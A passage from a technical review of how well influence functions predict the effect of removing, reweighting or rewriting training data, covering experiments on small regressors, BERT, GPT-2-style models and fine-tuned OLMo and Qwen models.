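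One experiment demonstrated the idea by removing a subset of the training data for a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. It used unrolled differentiation, which computes the derivative of the final parameters through every training step, instead of influence functions. The predicted outputs matched those of retrained models more closely than the original models' outputs did, both in their averages and in their whole distribution.

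Removing training data can change how much a model's predictions vary between training runs, and comparing only the average predictions would miss this. In a one-dimensional regression from the same paper, removing one data point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. With handwritten digits, the researchers used influence functions to find examples whose removal would make a network's output less variable, and retraining confirmed the reduction. Someone checking a correction should therefore compare both the average and the spread of the outputs over seeds.

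The estimate can disagree with retraining for reasons other than noise. Bae and colleagues showed that damping and early stopping change what the estimate predicts, so retraining with more seeds will not bring the two into full agreement.

### Why predictions fade with further training

Reusing the seed and data order removes less noise than one might hope. Schioppa and colleagues continued training twice from the same checkpoint with identical batches, but gave 16 training examples extra weight in one run. The distance between the two sets of parameters grew exponentially with the sum of the learning rates over all steps, quickly at first and then more slowly.

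They also prove an upper bound on this distance for stochastic gradient descent. With ε for the extra weight and S for the summed learning rates, it is

$$\lVert\theta_{\varepsilon}-\theta_0\rVert \;\le\; C\,\varepsilon\,S\,\big(1+e^{2AS}\big)$$

where C limits how much the extra weight can change the gradient, and A limits how fast the loss and its gradient can change with the parameters. The bound is proportional to ε, as a first-order estimate requires. But the factor that multiplies ε grows exponentially, so after long training even a small ε can move the parameters too far for the estimate to hold.

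For BERT, a language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews, the fitted growth rate in the slower phase was between 30 and 130 per unit of summed learning rate. At a growth rate of 100 and a learning rate of 0.00002, for example, the distance would grow by a factor of 2.7 every 500 steps.

To see how this affects predictions, they computed influence scores at a checkpoint for 32 training examples and 16 test examples. For each training example, they then continued training from the checkpoint with slightly less weight on that example, and compared the changes in test loss with the scores after every step. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then dropped quickly and fluctuated around zero. For a ResNet trained on colour photographs, it was never as high and declined steadily.

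Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence functions can predict only the effect of a limited number of fine-tuning steps, and that testing them against retraining from scratch is incorrect. The second claim goes further than their experiment supports. They computed influence at the starting checkpoint, before the model moved away from it, whereas people usually compute it at the end of training. They also used one run per down-weighted example, and two runs can end far apart even if the average effect over many seeds remains predictable.

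Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared influence functions with unrolled differentiation on the concrete data and found that the correlation rose with training time, reaching about 90% late in training. They also prove, without assuming a convex loss, that the two converge except for a component in directions where the loss is completely flat. The proof requires, among other things, learning rates that shrink over time and training that settles at a local minimum. This result is compatible with the fading that Schioppa and colleagues observed, because it concerns the derivative for an infinitesimal change in weight, computed at the parameters training has reached. It doesn't show that a finite change has the predicted effect.

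Even if influence is reliable only over short runs, it can still be useful there. Schioppa and colleagues took 50 training examples that supported a wrong prediction, changed their labels to the class the model should have predicted, and fine-tuned for at most 50 steps. On BERT, this corrected many more predictions than relabeling random examples that had the original label. On the ResNet, it raised the success rate by only 2% and reduced the number of steps by 6%. Most of the original labels were right, so the method changed predictions by adding wrong labels. The experiment is evidence that the selected examples matter, but it doesn't test whether repairing bad data works.

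### A removal that worked

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful positive result for language models. The study covered 15 grammatical phenomena, such as the agreement between "themselves" and its subject. For each one, it used EK-FAC to rank 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences by their influence on a model's preference for grammatical sentences over ungrammatical ones. It then removed the 60,000 most influential sentences, about 2.5% of the data, from among those that hand-written rules did not identify as containing the construction itself.

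The design closely follows the check described above. The experiment used five models of 67 million parameters, each with different starting parameters. Each retrained model had the same starting parameters and data order as its partner, and the test sentences were different from those used for the ranking. The control group matched the removed sentences in length and word frequency. Another control removed the sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the queries. Training the 270 models with data removed took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

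Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the matched random ones for every phenomenon and in all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. If influence had no effect, all five models would show a larger drop for a given phenomenon only one time in 32. Removing the sentences selected for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on the others by a median of only 0.3.

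The largest drops were mostly in phenomena that the models had hardly learned. On one type of question, the original models chose the grammatical sentence 31% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that some of the influential sentences may therefore support quirks of the test sentences rather than a grammatical rule.

They also point out that their test does not show whether the scores predict the size of an effect. The test could not measure this directly, because they divided each influence score by the square root of the example's self-influence. The division keeps examples with large gradients from dominating the ranking, but the resulting score no longer estimates the change in the output. It would also be a questionable choice for finding wrong labels, since mislabeled examples tend to have high self-influence and the division would move them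 down the list.

### Whether the ranking finds the known source

Sindlinger and colleagues reversed the order of the test. They first removed all the sentences with a known property, retrained to confirm that the model had learned the property from them, and then checked whether influence functions would have found those sentences. They trained GPT-2-style models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The properties were four grammatical phenomena and a large set of facts, each linking two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland.

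At the largest size, removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy from 86% to 54% on words like "any" and "anymore", which usually need a negation. Accuracy on facts fell by only 3.7 points in a model trained on a general corpus and 3.2 points in one trained on Wikipedia. The later tests used only queries that the full model answered correctly and the filtered model got wrong, which left 52 facts for the general corpus and 261 for Wikipedia.

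For the Wikipedia model and the largest model trained on the general corpus, the table shows the highest share of relevant sentences in the top ten of any influence ranking. The rankings ordered training sentences by the difference between their influence on the correct test sentence and their influence on an incorrect version.

| Property | Relevant sentences in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there is" or "there are" | up to 86% |
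| Word order in questions | up to 51% |
| Words that need a negation | up to 51% |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | up to 30% |
| Facts, general corpus | up to 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | up to 26% |

For reflexives, an ordinary keyword search filled all ten places with relevant sentences. It did as well as the best influence method on word order in questions and worse on the other properties.

A retrieved sentence without the property may still provide indirect evidence. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". In the experiments of Dai and colleagues, at most 34.1% of the 60,000 most influential sentences contained the construction. For the five phenomena with enough such sentences to test, removing a random 60,000 sentences containing the construction harmed the model less than removing the indirect evidence. The shares in the table therefore understate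 how many of the retrieved sentences affect the model.

The results for facts are harder to interpret. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the fact's two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Many were fragments, such as a place name and a date. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to having scaled every gradient to the same length, which gives more weight to a single mention in a short text.

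Correcting K-FAC's eigenvalues made almost no difference. Averaged over the four grammatical phenomena, relevant sentences filled 55.4% or 56.1% of the top ten places under EK-FAC, depending on the damping, and 55.0% or 55.9% under K-FAC. The two rankings had a correlation of at least 0.97. This is good evidence against running the second pass that the correction requires in this setting, but the comparison was narrow. It used compressed gradients, one model and one seed, and it measured the retrieval of relevant text rather than the effect of removing it.

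### When removing fine-tuning data changes little

Removing influential examples has worked less well in fine-tuning. Zhe Li and co-authors reported weak results in *Do influence functions work on large language models?* (2025). Luo and colleagues cite that paper and another for the finding that removing or upweighting examples selected by influence often works little better than doing the same to random ones.

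The second source is *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a July 2026 post by Rosser and Lee. They looked for the fine-tuning examples behind several habits of the open language model OLMo, removed those examples and retrained the model. The habits included using bold formatting, presenting both sides of a question and telling users that their feelings are valid. Most of the habits hardly changed, although the researchers tried many standard attribution methods, with and without access to the model's internals.

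The result may depend on which data one changes. In a comment on Rosser and Lee's post, a reader reported a quick replication in which removing bold formatting from the right responses reduced the model's use of bold, but changing only the coding examples had not been enough. The reader also could not reproduce the original gap between 29% and 96% in the use of bold, because the rate was already 69% without fine-tuning. The reader warned that the replication might have subtle errors, but removing fine-tuning examples cannot be expected to eliminate a habit the model had before fine-tuning. Rosser and Lee reran some of their key experiments starting from a model that had only been pretrained.

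Luo and colleagues compared removing fine-tuning examples with changing the same examples in other ways. They wanted each of their four models to decline questions that have no reliable answer. They ranked 64,000 fine-tuning examples with EK-FAC, using 300 such questions paired with suitable refusals as queries. They selected the 1,600 examples scored most helpful and the 1,600 scored most harmful (2.5% of the data each).

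One helpful example pairs a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with a refusal. A harmful one pairs a question about whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know" with a confident comparison. According to the influence estimate, removing the harmful examples or doubling the weight of the helpful ones should make the model decline more often.

Neither change did so reliably. The effects varied during training, were no better overall than those of random examples, and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Neither different weights nor groups of 800 or 3,200 examples produced a consistent pattern.

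### Rewriting the responses

The results changed when Luo and colleagues kept the selected questions but replaced the responses with either refusals drawn from 80 templates or short statements of willingness to help. The refusals made the models decline more often, and the statements of willingness made them decline less often. Both effects were stronger and lasted longer than those of making the same changes to random examples. Larger groups of examples generally had larger effects.

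The table shows how often the final models declined unanswerable questions after refusals replaced 1,600 responses.

| Model | Original data | Random examples | Helpful examples | Harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

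The influential examples had a clear advantage in seven of the eight cases. In the remaining case, the harmful examples in Gemma3-4B, the advantage was only about two percentage points.

The models also declined more questions they should have answered. In OLMo2-7B, rewriting the harmful examples raised the share of refusals that were unwarranted from 23% to 32%. Rewriting random examples raised it to 27%, so part of the increase came from adding refusals to the data, regardless of which examples were rewritten.

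A test on refusing dangerous requests, run only on OLMo2-7B, had a larger side effect. Rewriting helpful examples as refusals raised the safety score on one set of harmful requests from 0.792 to 0.880, while rewriting random examples left it almost unchanged at 0.795. But the score on XSTest, a benchmark for exaggerated refusals, fell from 0.516 to 0.252. Rewriting the harmful examples instead lowered it to 0.368, and rewriting random ones lowered it to 0.504. Luo and colleagues interpret this as a substantial risk of over-refusal. XSTest also fell to 0.252 when they rewrote the helpful examples to encourage compliance, so the score probably reflects more than over-refusal.

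The advantage over random selection was less consistent in this test. On the same set of harmful requests, encouraging compliance lowered the safety score to 0.334 with helpful examples, 0.346 with random ones, and 0.471 with harmful ones. A few hundred or thousand bad responses can evidently weaken a model's refusals wherever they appear in the training data.

Luo and colleagues say that rewriting should not count as a test of the influence score, because the score describes a change in the weight of the original example. But the relabelling formula does apply, since it subtracts the gradient under the old response from the gradient under the new one, and they computed essentially this difference. The refusals changed the predicted effect in the desired direction for every group, and the originally harmful examples became helpful. Retraining then moved the behaviour in that direction, which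 supports the sign of the relabelling estimate, though they did not compare the estimate's size with the measured change.

Their comparison of selection methods also supports using the inverse curvature. On OLMo2-1B, they rewrote examples chosen by EK-FAC, by the plain gradient product, by training loss and by several other methods. Late in training, rewriting EK-FAC's choices had the largest effects, while most other methods had effects close to those of random selection. The ranking from this small model was also useful for the three other models, which could save computation when the target model is large.

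### Which explanation fits the evidence

An inaccurate solver can ruin a prediction. When Schioppa and colleagues computed influence with conjugate gradients, the scores had no predictive power, because that method requires a matrix with positive eigenvalues. The smallest eigenvalue of their ResNet's Hessian was about −5, far too negative for a typical damping of 0.0001 to offset. But EK-FAC's errors alone probably don't explain the failed removals in fine-tuning. Dai and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both used EK-FAC from the same software and removed about the same share of the data, but only Dai and colleagues found a reliable effect. None of these language-model studies repeated its removals with ASTRA or a converged Neumann series, so a more accurate product might still help.

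The first-order estimate becomes less accurate as the change grows. For a simple mean, removing 2.5% of the data makes the estimate only 2.5% too small, which would not reverse its sign. In a deep network, the diverging training runs can make the error much larger. Removing 800 examples matched the predictions no better than removing 1,600, which suggests that the size of the change was not the main problem. This evidence is only moderate, because a smaller group's effect is also harder to detect.

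Redundant data is a better explanation for the results. A small model trained from scratch on a fixed corpus has no other source for what it would have learned from the removed sentences. A pretrained model has learned much of its behaviour before fine-tuning, and the remaining fine-tuning examples can supply the rest. The estimate for removing one example allows for the other examples, because they contribute to the curvature. But adding up individual estimates ignores the overlap between examples, and influence functions computed on the fine-tuning data do not measure what pretraining contributed.

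The effect also depends on whether examples are removed or rewritten. Suppose a model learns only how often responses decline a question, and 100 of 64,000 responses do so. Removing 1,600 responses that do not decline raises the share from 0.156% to 0.160%. Rewriting the same 1,600 as refusals raises it to 2.66%, about 17 times the original share. The influence formulas predict this difference for the same reason that they predict a small effect from removing a memorised wrong label and a much larger one from relabelling it.

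A weak effect after removal may therefore be what the estimate predicted. Luo and colleagues measured the direction of each change and its advantage over random selection, but did not compare its size with the prediction. Their removals were a weak test of the estimate if the predicted change was small compared with the variation between runs, but contradict it if the predicted change was large. Anyone planning a check can first train a few models on the original data, measure how much the output varies, and use the formula for m to see whether the predicted change would be detectable with the number of runs they can do.
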